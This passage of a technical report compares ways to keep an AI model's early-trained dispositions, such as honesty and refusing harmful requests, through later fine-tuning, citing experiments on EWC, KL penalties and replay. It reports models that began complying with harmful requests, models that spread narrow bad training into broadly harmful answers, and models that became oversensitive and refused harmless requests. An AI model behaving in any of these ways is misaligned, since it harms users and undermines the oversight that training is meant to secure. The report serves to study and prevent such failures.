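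To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one game, Breakout, and added random noise to its weights. The agent tolerated noise better when it was concentrated on weights with low Fisher information than when it was spread evenly, so the diagonal Fisher information does provide some information about importance. But noise confined to weights that, by the Fisher estimate, had no effect on the output should have been harmless, and it damaged play as much as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method overstates the certainty that some weights are unimportant. This means that later training can erode an early disposition by changing weights that the anchor barely constrains.

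### How trainers compute the Fisher information

The original paper did not specify how to compute the Fisher information, and later researchers have used different methods. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of these methods. All five start from the slope of an answer's log-probability with respect to a weight, but differ in which answers they use and when they square the slope.

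The robot owns up about the broken vase with probability 0.9. If one weight sets this probability through a logistic curve, the slope of the log-probability is 0.1 for owning up and −0.9 for denying it. The exact method averages the squared slopes using the robot's own probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Sampling draws one answer from the robot and squares its slope, which gives 0.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.81 with probability 0.1, so the average is also 0.09. The empirical Fisher uses only the answer marked as correct in the training data. If that answer is always owning up, the result is 0.01, a ninth of the exact value.

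The batched method adds up the slopes of many examples before squaring, because common software provides the total more easily than the individual slopes. Suppose the robot sees ten such cases and owning up is correct in nine. The slopes are 0.1 nine times and −0.9 once, so they cancel and the estimate is zero. Squaring each slope and then averaging would give 0.09. Van de Ven thinks the batched method is probably the most used in the field, since two popular software libraries rely on it.

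He tested all five on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, split into five tasks of two classes each:

| Method | Final accuracy | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all old examples | 84.9% | 972 |
| Exact, 500 old examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| Sampled answers | 83.8% | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.3% | 817 |
| Batched, 128 examples at a time | 83.4% | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 |

These are averages over 30 runs, with each method at its best λ. van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, using fewer examples if computing time is short. But the exact method leads the empirical one by 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 1 point if the runs are independent. Their ranking is therefore less certain than the gap between using any penalty and using none.

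The effect on λ is much larger. On an easier test with handwritten digits, every method reached about 99 per cent, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude higher than the exact one. A trainer who copies λ from a paper that computed F differently may therefore get an anchor that has almost no effect, or one that blocks nearly all learning. Readers can tell how much protection "EWC with λ = 400" provides only if they also know how F was computed.

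### Why confident behaviour gets little protection

As in the earlier logistic example, the Fisher information shrinks as a network becomes more certain. For a robot that owns up with probability 0.99, the exact value is about 0.01, but the empirical value is only 0.0001. Trainers normally measure importance at the end of a stage, when the network fits its training data best, so the problem is common. In an extreme case from engineering, *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) computed the importance scores after training had converged and found that the EWC penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss and had no effect. It fixed this by computing the scores earlier, at the tenth pass through the data.

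A low score is correct for small changes, because nudging a very confident robot hardly alters what it does, but it understates the effect of large ones. To bring the robot from 99 per cent down to 50, the weight has to move by about 4.6, which raises the loss on an example of owning up by 0.68. With λ = 1, the penalty for this move is only 0.10 if F is exact, and 0.001 if F is empirical. The quadratic formula extrapolates from the flat region where the robot started, so it doesn't account for the steeper part of the curve.

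Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, propose reversing the sign of the network's raw scores when computing importance. This turns a confident right answer into a confident wrong one, where the slope is large. The importance becomes 0.98 for the robot at 99 per cent and 0.25 for a robot at 50 per cent. This reverses the usual order, so the settled disposition is anchored more strongly. They report that the method significantly outperforms standard EWC and several variants on image classification and on instruction training with images and text.

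Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to what the penalty preserves. EWC with the empirical Fisher is, to a first approximation, a penalty on the squared change in each old example's loss. Examples that the network fits badly, including corrupted ones in his tests, dominate the penalty because the loss on well-fitted examples has almost no slope. In the robot's first stage, a few mislabelled conversations could affect the stiffness more than thousands of routine honest ones. Wiest divides out the size of each example's slope at the output, so that well-fitted and badly fitted examples count about equally. On ImageNet-R, a set of images in varied artistic styles, this raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1.

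Squaring also affects correctability. The penalty is the same whether an old example's loss goes up or down, so it penalizes an improvement on the old task as much as an equally large deterioration. It therefore resists a correction that makes the robot more honest in first-stage situations as much as it resists pressure that makes the robot less honest.

### Other measures of importance

Synaptic intelligence (SI) measures each weight's importance during the early training. Liu and Chang describe it as tracking how much each weight contributes to the fall in the loss. The trainer multiplies the weight's movement at each step by the slope of the loss, adds up these products over the stage, and divides the total by the square of the distance the weight travelled. Suppose the loss is quadratic in a weight, with curvature h, and the weight moves a distance d to the minimum. The loss falls by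 hd²/2, and dividing by d² leaves h/2, so in this simple case SI recovers the curvature without a separate calculation at the end.

SI assigns importance to a weight based on its movement during training, so a weight that was already right when the stage began gets none. This matters if the first stage starts from a network that has already learned a great deal. Some of its existing weights may be essential to the robot's honesty, and SI would not penalize later changes to them.

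Memory aware synapses (MAS) measures each weight's importance by how much changing it alters the overall size of the network's raw scores. This requires no correct answers, so a trainer can compute it on any situations in which the disposition ought to hold. MAS also avoids EWC's vanishing slopes, but Liu and Chang find that it protects weights that the old task did not need. For example, if the robot gave a raw score of 2 to owning up and −6 to shouting at the resident, it would shout about once in 3,000 times. MAS would still assign the shouting score three times as much importance, because −6 is three times as large as 2 in absolute value.

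Liu and Chang regard this as redundant protection that makes new learning harder. For an image classifier they are surely right, since a class that the network has firmly rejected rarely affects its accuracy. But when the first stage trains dispositions, the designers' main goal may be to keep a harmful action extremely unlikely, and that depends on the weights behind its large negative score.

L2-SP, whose last two letters stand for "starting point", gives every weight the same stiffness. It requires only the starting weights, so a trainer can use it when the early training data are unavailable. The two-weight table shows its drawback: the uniform penalty reached a lower sum and did more damage. The uniform penalty in the digit experiments of Kirkpatrick and colleagues was nearly the same as L2-SP.

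| Method | What sets a weight's stiffness | When the trainer measures it |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | How strongly the probabilities of answers respond to the weight | After the early stage |
| SI | How much the weight's movement lowered the loss | During the early stage |
| MAS | How strongly the size of the raw scores responds to the weight | After the early stage |
| L2-SP | Nothing, all weights get the same | Not needed |

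### One penalty per task or one for all

Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a new penalty for every task, centred on the weights at the end of that task, and kept the earlier penalties. Huszár objected in his 2017 note, and in a 2018 letter to the journal that had published EWC, that this counts the early data twice. The weights after task B already reflect the penalty toward A, so a penalty centred on them includes A's influence. Keeping A's own penalty during a third task adds that influence again.

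An example with one weight is enough to check the argument. Let task A have its minimum at 0 and task B at 1, both with stiffness 1. After training on B with A's penalty, the weight settles at 0.5. The two losses together form a quadratic with its minimum at 0.5 and a stiffness of 2. Huszár's single penalty, centred on the latest weights with the stiffnesses added, reproduces this quadratic exactly. Separate penalties centred on 0 and 0.5 also have a total stiffness of 2, but their combined minimum is at 0.25, which is too close to A's minimum. If a third task then pulls toward 1 with stiffness 1, the weight should settle at 0.67, but separate penalties leave it at 0.5.

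*Reply to Huszár* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2018) defends the penalty as empirically valid. This is compatible with Huszár's position. He called EWC remarkably effective and pointed out that a trainer who tunes λ for each task can offset the bias without noticing it. He objects to the derivation of the penalty for the third and later tasks, and his arithmetic there is correct.

The single penalty also saves storage, because the trainer keeps only one set of old weights and one running total of stiffness, however many tasks there are. For trainers who want to revisit old data, Huszár offers another version that keeps a separate penalty for each task but corrects the centres. In the example, the centre of B's penalty moves from 0.5 to 1, the value that training on B alone would give. The trainer can then cleanly remove one dataset's penalty and train on that dataset again, which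 a merged total does not allow.

Online EWC also keeps a running total, but multiplies the old total by a decay factor, say 0.9, before adding each new task's Fisher information. Liu and Chang say its purpose is to gradually forget outdated information and save memory. If every task contributes a stiffness of 1, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The first task's contribution shrinks to 0.39 after ten tasks and to 0.00003 after a hundred.

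### How stiffness accumulates until learning stalls

Without decay, the total stiffness grows with every task. If each task pulls with a stiffness of 1 and then adds 1 to the total, the second task moves the weight halfway to its own target, the eleventh moves it an eleventh of the way, and the hundred-and-first moves it about a hundredth of the way.

Such a rigid network may or may not preserve its earliest dispositions, depending on where the penalties are centred. In the next table, the first stage sets the weight to 0, every later task pulls it toward 1, and all pulls and penalties have stiffness 1. The last column shows how far a new correction, also of stiffness 1, would move the weight, as a fraction of the distance from the penalties' combined centre to the correction's target.

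| Penalty | Retention after 10 tasks | Retention after 100 tasks | Correction accepted after 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, toward the first-stage weights only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One per task, as in the original EWC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Single, with added stiffness | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Single, with a decay factor of 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Huszár's version gives every task equal influence, so after a hundred tasks the first stage has only a hundredth of the total. By then the network is almost impossible to correct and has also lost the early disposition. The double-counting that he criticised keeps half of the disposition, because it favours whatever came first. That bias is useful to a designer who cares more about early values than later skills, but the fixed penalty retains just as much of the disposition and leaves the network far easier to correct. However,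 the fixed penalty does not protect what the robot learns in between.

This is a worst case, with one weight and a hundred tasks that all pull it the same way. In a large network, new tasks can often use weights that earlier ones left free, and learning stalls only when those run out. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, tested several methods on 200 shuffles of the digit images in a small network with 50 hidden units. They use "catastrophic remembering" to describe a network that keeps old knowledge so rigidly that it can no longer learn.

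The clearest stall was in FOO-VB Diagonal, a Bayesian relative of EWC that tracks the uncertainty of each weight and never discards old evidence. By the end, its accuracy on each newly learned task had levelled off at around 70 per cent. Online EWC and SI averaged 88.5 and 87.0 per cent on the last five tasks, but both used running estimates of importance that favour recent tasks. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a network of limited size stops learning if its weights only ever get stiffer, but it does not show that EWC itself stalls.

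Bonnet and colleagues' own method, MESU, gradually discards evidence from tasks outside a window of recent ones. It reached 91.3 per cent on the last five tasks, but FOO-VB Diagonal had the higher average over all 200. Forgetting increased plasticity but reduced performance on the oldest tasks, which is where an early disposition would be. The best window was about five tasks for narrow networks and 20 or more for wider ones, so extra capacity postpones the stall.

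Bonnet and colleagues also found that EWC and SI depend on clear boundaries between tasks. When the researchers cut 11 image tasks into 16 pieces each and cycled through the pieces, both methods performed much worse, because they no longer measured importance at the end of a task. The robot's makers have one such boundary if they decide when the first stage ends, but none if its values and skills develop together.

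High stiffness can also make training numerically unstable. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues show in *How Do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* that a quadratic penalty works by mixing the current weights with the old ones at every training step. With learning rate η and total stiffness k, plain gradient descent replaces a weight w, whose old value was a, with (1 − ηk)w + ηka, then adds the update from the new task. If ηk is 0.1, each step returns the weight a tenth of the way to a. If ηk is above 1, the weight overshoots a, and above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last and training diverges. At a learning rate of 0.001, this happens when the stiffness exceeds 2,000. Unless the penalty has a cap or a decay factor, a trainer whose stiffest weights approach that limit has to lower the learning rate, which slows learning in every other weight too.

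## How the two penalties are related and which situations each one covers

For small changes, a KL penalty on outputs and EWC's penalty on weights are nearly the same, because Fisher information is the curvature of the KL divergence. They differ more when changes are large. The two penalties also measure change over different sets of situations, which matters most for a disposition that the model learned early and rarely shows.

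### From KL divergence to Fisher information

Take one situation and one weight, and move the weight by a small amount d. KL(ρ, π) is minus the average change in the log-probability of an answer, where the average is over the old policy's answers. For small d, each log-probability changes by about

s × d + ½ × c × d²

where s is its slope and c its curvature. The slopes average to zero. Each answer's probability p changes at the rate p × s, and these rates have to cancel because the probabilities always add up to one. The average slope is zero wherever the weight sits, so its own rate of change is also zero, which means that the average of s² plus the average of c is zero. The average of s² is the Fisher information F, so the average of c is −F, and

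KL ≈ ½ × F × d²

With many weights, d is a list of changes and F is a table with one entry for every pair of weights. The formula becomes ½ dᵀFd, which means multiplying each entry by the changes in its two weights, adding up the results and halving the total. Both directions of the KL divergence give this approximation.

EWC averages F over first-stage situations, keeps only the diagonal entries (those that pair a weight with itself), and multiplies them by λ. It therefore approximates λ times the KL divergence on old data, so λ has the same role as β in a KL penalty. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) uses the same expansion for probability distributions over weights and recovers EWC by keeping only the diagonal.

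The approximation is very good for small moves. Suppose a single weight sets the robot's chance of owning up about the vase, and that chance starts at 0.5. Raising the weight by 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, whether calculated exactly or by the formula. Raising it by 4 gives 1.33 nats exactly and 2.0 by the formula. When the chance fell from 99 per cent to 50 in the earlier example, EWC's penalty was only 0.10, but the exact divergence is 0.64 nats. A KL penalty avoids these errors because the trainer recalculates it from the current policy at every step, while EWC uses a curvature measured once, at the end of the first stage.

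The error from interacting weights, described earlier, is separate. It comes from keeping only the diagonal, and the full table F would avoid it.

### Whether EWC protects the firmest dispositions least

EWC penalizes changes to a network's firmest dispositions least, because Fisher information shrinks as the network becomes more certain. For a choice between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the Fisher information of the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), is p(1 − p), which falls to about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999.

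Suppose the second stage of training contains only examples in which the robot denies breaking the vase. Each example has a loss of −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the robot admits breaking it, and lowers the logit with a gradient of size p. Under EWC, the logit settles where p equals λF times the distance it has moved. A KL penalty in the usual direction, measured on the same situation, opposes the change with a gradient of size βp(1 − p) times that distance.

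| Chance of owning up at first | Fisher information | After training, EWC with λ = 1 | After training, KL penalty with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 26% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 28% | 52% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 7% | 72% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 86% |

The robot that starts out most honest remains the most honest under the KL penalty but ends up the least honest under EWC. Raising λ helps the moderately firm dispositions first. At λ = 100, the robot that started at 99 per cent falls only to 97, but the one that started at 99.99 still falls to 11. A very firm disposition may survive a short second stage because it has further to move, but the anchor would contribute little to that.

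When the robot is trained on rewards instead, and denying earns r more reward than owning up, the force on the logit is r × p(1 − p), which shrinks with confidence just as the Fisher information does. EWC then holds a firm disposition near its starting point as long as λ is more than about 2.7 times r. With λ at five times r, a robot that starts out owning up 99 per cent of the time drops only to 98.7 per cent. Below the threshold, the force grows faster than the anchor's pull as the robot becomes less certain, and the robot ends up denying most of the time. Firm dispositions are therefore most at risk when someone trains the robot on contrary examples.

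Liu and Chang's remedy for this weakness is to reverse the raw scores. They tested it on a model that learned four image-and-text tasks in a row. By the end, the model had lost 91 per cent of its gains on the second task with standard EWC, and 27 per cent with their version. Accuracy on the newest task was almost identical, at 59.3 and 59.4 per cent, so the extra retention did not come from learning the new task less well.

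Liu and Chang's image-classification results are more dramatic but harder to interpret. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 50 classes learned first and the rest in five steps, final accuracy rose from 11.4 to 66.2 per cent. They built these experiments on PyCIL, a software library which van de Ven says uses the crude batched estimate of the Fisher information, so part of the improvement may come from a weak baseline. The experiments are a poor guide to how much a better Fisher calculation alone would recover, although the arithmetic of saturation doesn't depend on them.

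### Which situations the distance covers

Suppose the robot also learned in its first stage to refuse strangers who ask to be let in while the residents are out. It refuses 99 per cent of the time. These requests made up one in a thousand of its first-stage situations, and none occur in the second stage.

A KL penalty in the second stage compares the two policies only on second-stage prompts, so it does not cover the refusal. EWC does include the visits, but they contribute very little. Each visit has a Fisher information of about 0.01 on the refusal's logit, and averaging over a thousand situations reduces this to 0.00001. By comparison, one everyday choice on which the robot is undecided contributes 0.25.

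An example with two weights shows the consequences. Let u be the robot's willingness to do what anyone asks and v its willingness to do what residents ask. Both start at 0. The logit for obeying a resident is u + v, and the logit for refusing a stranger is 4.6 − 4u. The second stage trains the robot to obey residents more readily, until u + v = 2. Raising v alone would achieve this without changing the refusal logit, but ordinary training raises both weights equally.

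| Anchor during the second stage | u | Robot refuses the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 64% |
| KL penalty on residents' requests | 1.00 | 64% |
| EWC, strangers in one old situation in 1,000 | 1.00 | 64% |
| EWC, strangers in half the old situations | 0.76 | 83% |
| KL penalty on both kinds of request | 0 | 99% |

These figures assume that training reaches u + v = 2 whatever the anchor. The ordinary KL penalty depends only on the sum, so it is the same for the harmless and harmful solutions. It can protect the refusal only by limiting the new learning. If a stronger β stopped training at u + v = 1, the robot would still refuse 93 per cent of the time but would have learned only half of what the makers wanted.

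EWC fails here even though its data includes the right situations, because they contribute too little to the Fisher calculation. Giving requests from strangers half the weight in that calculation helps, but EWC still penalizes changes to v because v affects everyday requests, and this pushes part of the change into u. A direct KL penalty on both kinds of request avoids this problem. Both remedies require the makers to know that refusing strangers is a disposition worth protecting and to have examples of it.

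*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the KL divergence measured on an old task's own prompts to bound the fall in reward on that task. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, it can fall by at most the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the fall to 0.1. Divergence measured on new prompts does not bound the fall in reward on the old task.

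Even an average over old prompts can hide a rare failure. If the robot goes from refusing strangers 99 per cent of the time to 1 per cent, the KL divergence is 4.5 nats for each visit from a stranger. If only one situation in a thousand is such a visit, this adds just 0.0045 nats to the average. A trainer who monitors the average would probably not notice.

### Penalties that match outputs or activations

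Several methods combine features of the two penalties. Learning without forgetting, which Li and Hoiem introduced for image classifiers, runs the old network on the new task's inputs before training and records its output probabilities. Training then penalizes departures from those probabilities. The method needs no old data, but like the ordinary KL penalty, it doesn't cover situations missing from the new data, so the robot could match the recorded outputs on every training input and still lose its refusal.

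Dark experience replay keeps a small buffer of earlier inputs with the raw scores, or logits, that the network gave them, and penalizes the squared difference between those scores and the current ones. This penalty is equally stiff at every level of confidence, so it does not saturate. If it is half the squared change in the logit, the robots in the first table own up 40, 80, 97 and 99.97 per cent of the time after training.

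The buffer still has to contain the right situations. If the trainer stores 500 first-stage examples at random and strangers appear in one situation in a thousand, the buffer has a 61 per cent chance of containing no strangers. But a trainer can inspect a buffer and choose its contents, which is much harder with a set of Fisher values. The makers could, for example, add more visits from strangers and leave out the gossip.

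LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space) limits changes to a network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. The trainer runs the original and current networks on the new training data and penalizes the squared distance between their activations. This can preserve a distinction that the current outputs don't reveal, such as the one between residents and strangers, but the output layer can still learn to ignore it. Activations may also change little on the new data but a great deal in situations that data doesn't include.

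| Method | What the trainer compares | On which situations |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Output probabilities | New training prompts |
| Learning without forgetting | Output probabilities | New training inputs |
| LDIFS | Internal activations | New training inputs |
| EWC | Weights, scaled by Fisher information | Old data, summarised once |
| Dark experience replay | Raw output scores | Stored old examples |

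### When distance on the new task predicts forgetting

The gap in coverage would matter less if a network that changes little on the new task also changed little elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that this is often the case. It compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy answers from an outside source, with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just produced. The reinforcement learning used a simple reward for success and no KL penalty.

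"RL's Razor" compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on two models. One is a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and the other is a robot-control model, trained to pick up a can. The paper reports dozens of training runs with different settings for each task, and compares the best trade-offs each method reached between new and old abilities. With reinforcement learning, old abilities hardly changed as new-task accuracy rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing some old abilities, most severely when the new task was mathematics.

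To find out what determined forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test in which they could train to convergence. A network first learned from 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. It was then trained only to tell whether a digit was odd or even. Any digit label of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies were perfect. They measured forgetting on the clothing images. A quadratic curve in KL(ρ, π), measured on the new digit task, explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93 per cent for the usual direction, KL(π, ρ). In the language models, the curve for KL(ρ, π) explained 71 per cent.

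Changes in weights and activations predicted forgetting less well than output distance on the new inputs did. In the small test, weight change scaled by Fisher information from the old task explained 58 per cent, and the two measures of activation change explained 52 and 55. This is awkward for EWC, which penalizes that scaled weight change. But these networks were trained without an EWC penalty, so the result shows how well the quantity tracks forgetting, not how well penalizing it would prevent forgetting.

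A small example shows why on-policy training stays closer. Suppose a robot asked for a cup takes one from the kitchen 60 per cent of the time, takes one from the dining room 20 per cent of the time, and fails the other 20 per cent. Rewarding success raises the probabilities of the two successful actions in proportion, to 75 and 25 per cent, which puts the new policy 0.22 nats from the original. Training on demonstrations that always use the dining room also produces a robot that always succeeds, but its policy is 1.61 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1, on-policy training converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL(π, ρ). The proof requires a kind of policy family that neural networks don't generally form, so they offer it to explain the tendency and don't claim that real networks reach the minimum.

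Two further experiments support their account. Supervised training on digit labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network's answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on answers from a model that had been through reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended more on the outputs the network learned than on the algorithm.

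On-policy training tends to find a nearby solution to each task, but nothing pulls the policy back toward the first-stage policy afterwards, so it is still not an anchor as this report uses the word. Over a long series of tasks, small moves in a consistent direction could add up.

### Replications and disputes

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the basic difference on two model families with up to 8 billion parameters. When the largest Llama model was trained on arithmetic puzzles, supervised fine-tuning gained 25.5 percentage points on the puzzles and lost 36.4 on other tasks, while reinforcement learning gained 60.4 and lost nothing. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. But the penalty was weak. At β = 0.05, a reward gap of 1 can multiply an answer's odds by 485 million. The experiment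 is therefore weak evidence about what a strong KL penalty would add.

The link between divergence and forgetting was looser, with a correlation of 0.52. In one case, a small Llama model trained on its own earlier answers to general-knowledge questions moved 39 nats from its starting point and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. The same model moved farther when trained on a larger model's answers, 48 nats, but lost only 28.9 points.

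Other tests are also mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores, which are closer to the dispositions at issue here, both fell as models moved further from their starting point during mathematics training. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link between larger divergence and more forgetting on one dataset, but on another, larger divergence often went with less forgetting. That comparison had only six data points for each model and task, so it is weak evidence either way.

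Researchers disagree more sharply about whether on-policy data explains the better retention. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that earlier comparisons used poor settings for supervised fine-tuning. On a tool-use task, lowering the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update) reduced new-task accuracy by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the old abilities. In one of Chen and colleagues' experimental setups, a retuned supervised run matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but it fell short on the new task.

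In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones and varied which of the two wrote the training answers, while holding the rest of the procedure fixed. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and it made little difference which model had written the answers.

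These results count against the claim that learning without forgetting requires on-policy data. They are weaker evidence against the link between forgetting and KL divergence, because smaller steps over a fixed amount of training probably also keep the policy closer to its starting point. On-policy training may still be the safer default, since Joshi and colleagues found that an on-policy method tolerated a wider range of settings than ordinary supervised training.

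A low learning rate has a weakness in a long second stage that short experiments, such as Joshi and colleagues' two passes through the data, do not expose. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that divides its probability between old and new behaviour, and proves that the best fit to new data alone gives the old behaviour no probability. As in the one-weight case, a lower learning rate only delays reaching that optimum. The theorem probably overstates the danger to a real language model, which can answer different prompts differently without taking probability from one to serve another. But where old and new situations share weights, as the stranger's visit and the residents' requests do, good retention after two passes does not guarantee good retention after two thousand.

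## Experiments that measure retained behaviour and new learning together

The most direct tests of anchors on a trained disposition use language models that have learned to refuse harmful requests. Researchers train such a model on a new task, then measure how often it complies with harmful requests and how well it does the new task. The first score measures retention and the second measures plasticity. Plasticity is only a rough guide to correctability, because learning a new skill, such as solving equations, is different from unlearning an unwanted behaviour.

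### Refusals after training on ordinary tasks

In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage used 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded harmful, which teach a model not to refuse too much. In the second stage, the model learned one of three ordinary tasks: solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K problem set, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing Python code. The researchers then sent it harmful requests from three public test sets, and a separate safety model judged the answers.

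| Method | Maths: harmful compliance | Maths: task score | Reviews: harmful compliance | Reviews: task score | Code: harmful compliance | Code: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 66.0% | 24.8 | 6.2% | 95.4 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8 | 1.6% | 92.2 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4 | 2.1% | 94.5 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.7% | 94.4 | 0.5% | 18.9 |

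This second-stage data was all harmless, but without an anchor the model complied with two thirds of the harmful requests after learning mathematics. EWC constrained the model too little on mathematics, where most of the damage remained, and too much on code, where the model lost more than half its score. No single λ is likely to fix both, because a higher one would preserve more refusals after mathematics training but leave even less room to learn code. Alssum and colleagues attribute the result to EWC's known difficulty in balancing stability and plasticity. Saturation may also have contributed, because a model that refuses very confidently has low Fisher information on its refusals.

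Their version of learning without forgetting holds the network's last-layer activations near their old values, whereas the original method matches output probabilities. The penalty applies only to the new training inputs, which in this test included no harmful requests, yet the refusals survived. The earlier example of the robot and the stranger showed that such a penalty can miss a rare disposition completely. Here that gap did little damage, perhaps because thousands of mathematics problems constrain the last layer so tightly that few changes could affect other inputs without also affecting those problems. The method lost 4.4 points on mathematics, more than any other in the table.

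Dark experience replay kept 250 harmful requests from the first stage, or 500 for the coding task, along with the model's original raw scores on them. A-GEM also stores examples, and it cancels the part of each update that would raise the loss on them. It did about as well. After training on code, the model complied with 0.4 per cent of harmful requests and lost nothing on the main coding score.

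### Harmful examples in the new data

Alssum and colleagues then replaced some of the mathematics problems with harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This is a harder test for an anchor because the new data train the model directly against its old disposition.

| Share of harmful data | No anchor | Learning without forgetting | Dark experience replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
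| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

Learning without forgetting appears to limit harmful compliance when 10 per cent of the data is harmful, but to fail at 20 per cent. The 10 per cent result may be unreliable, because the method's harmful compliance matches its result on clean data to one decimal place on all three tasks. Its main scores on mathematics and reviews also match their clean-data values. Separate training runs rarely agree that closely, so one set of figures may have ended up in both tables by mistake. If so, the method could start to fail well below 20 per cent.

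A-GEM did very well on clean data, but harmful compliance rose to 16.6 per cent when a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful. The ranking held on other models. On Mistral-7B, with the default share of harmful data, dark experience replay cut harmful compliance from 83.7 to 7.1 per cent and kept the mathematics score within 1.6 points of ordinary training. Learning without forgetting cut harmful compliance to 12.5 per cent but lost 13.2 points on mathematics.

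Dark experience replay made the model refuse more harmless requests, which neither of the two main scores measures. After training on the mathematics data with a tenth of it harmful, the model refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 3.0 per cent for learning without forgetting and 1.3 per cent with no anchor. Alssum and colleagues suspect that replaying extra safety data makes a model oversensitive, and the contents of the buffer support this. The first stage had taught the model both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that resemble them, but the buffer held only the refusals, so the anchor preserved the first behaviour and let the second drift.

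### Emergent misalignment under a KL penalty

A model that refuses too little fails in the situations its safety training covered. Emergent misalignment is a wider failure, in which a model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow area also behaves badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write code with hidden security flaws gave harmful answers to everyday questions.

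*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an anchor prevents this spread. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 5,400 subtly bad answers in each of four areas: code, law, medicine and security. During training, a KL penalty compared the model's output probabilities with those of the original, but only on the narrow training data. They then asked 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training topic and had a larger language model grade the answers.

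With β = 0.1, broad misalignment fell from 25.3 to 2.2 per cent after training on legal data and from 26.3 to 2.0 per cent after training on security data. As with learning without forgetting, a penalty measured on the new data alone preserved behaviour well outside it. The experiment also measured whether the model had learned the narrow behaviour. Nobody wants bad legal advice, but the measure is useful, because it asks the model for answers that the reference policy would rarely give. A separate series of runs varied the strength of the penalty:

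| β | Legal: broad misalignment | Legal: narrow behaviour learned | Medical: broad misalignment | Medical: narrow behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.7% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 18.4% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

The penalty was partly selective, suppressing the broad change sooner than the narrow one. At β = 0.1, the medical model kept 69 per cent of the narrow behaviour and only 8 per cent of the broad misalignment. The legal model kept only 40 per cent of the narrow behaviour. By β = 0.3, both models had learned almost nothing. The useful range of β was therefore small and depended on the topic.

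Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The legal result at β = 0.1 is 2.2 per cent in the main comparison and 3.0 per cent in the series above, which gives some idea of the noise, but this difference is much smaller than the fall from 25 per cent. Kaczér and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, where the penalty cut broad misalignment on legal data from 40.8 to 5.8 per cent.

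LDIFS, the penalty on internal activations, had little effect. Broad misalignment on legal data stayed between 25 and 27 per cent as the penalty's coefficient rose from 0.01 to 1, so the penalty was probably too weak throughout that range. This result is therefore poor evidence against activation penalties in general, especially since Alssum and colleagues got good retention from a closely related one.

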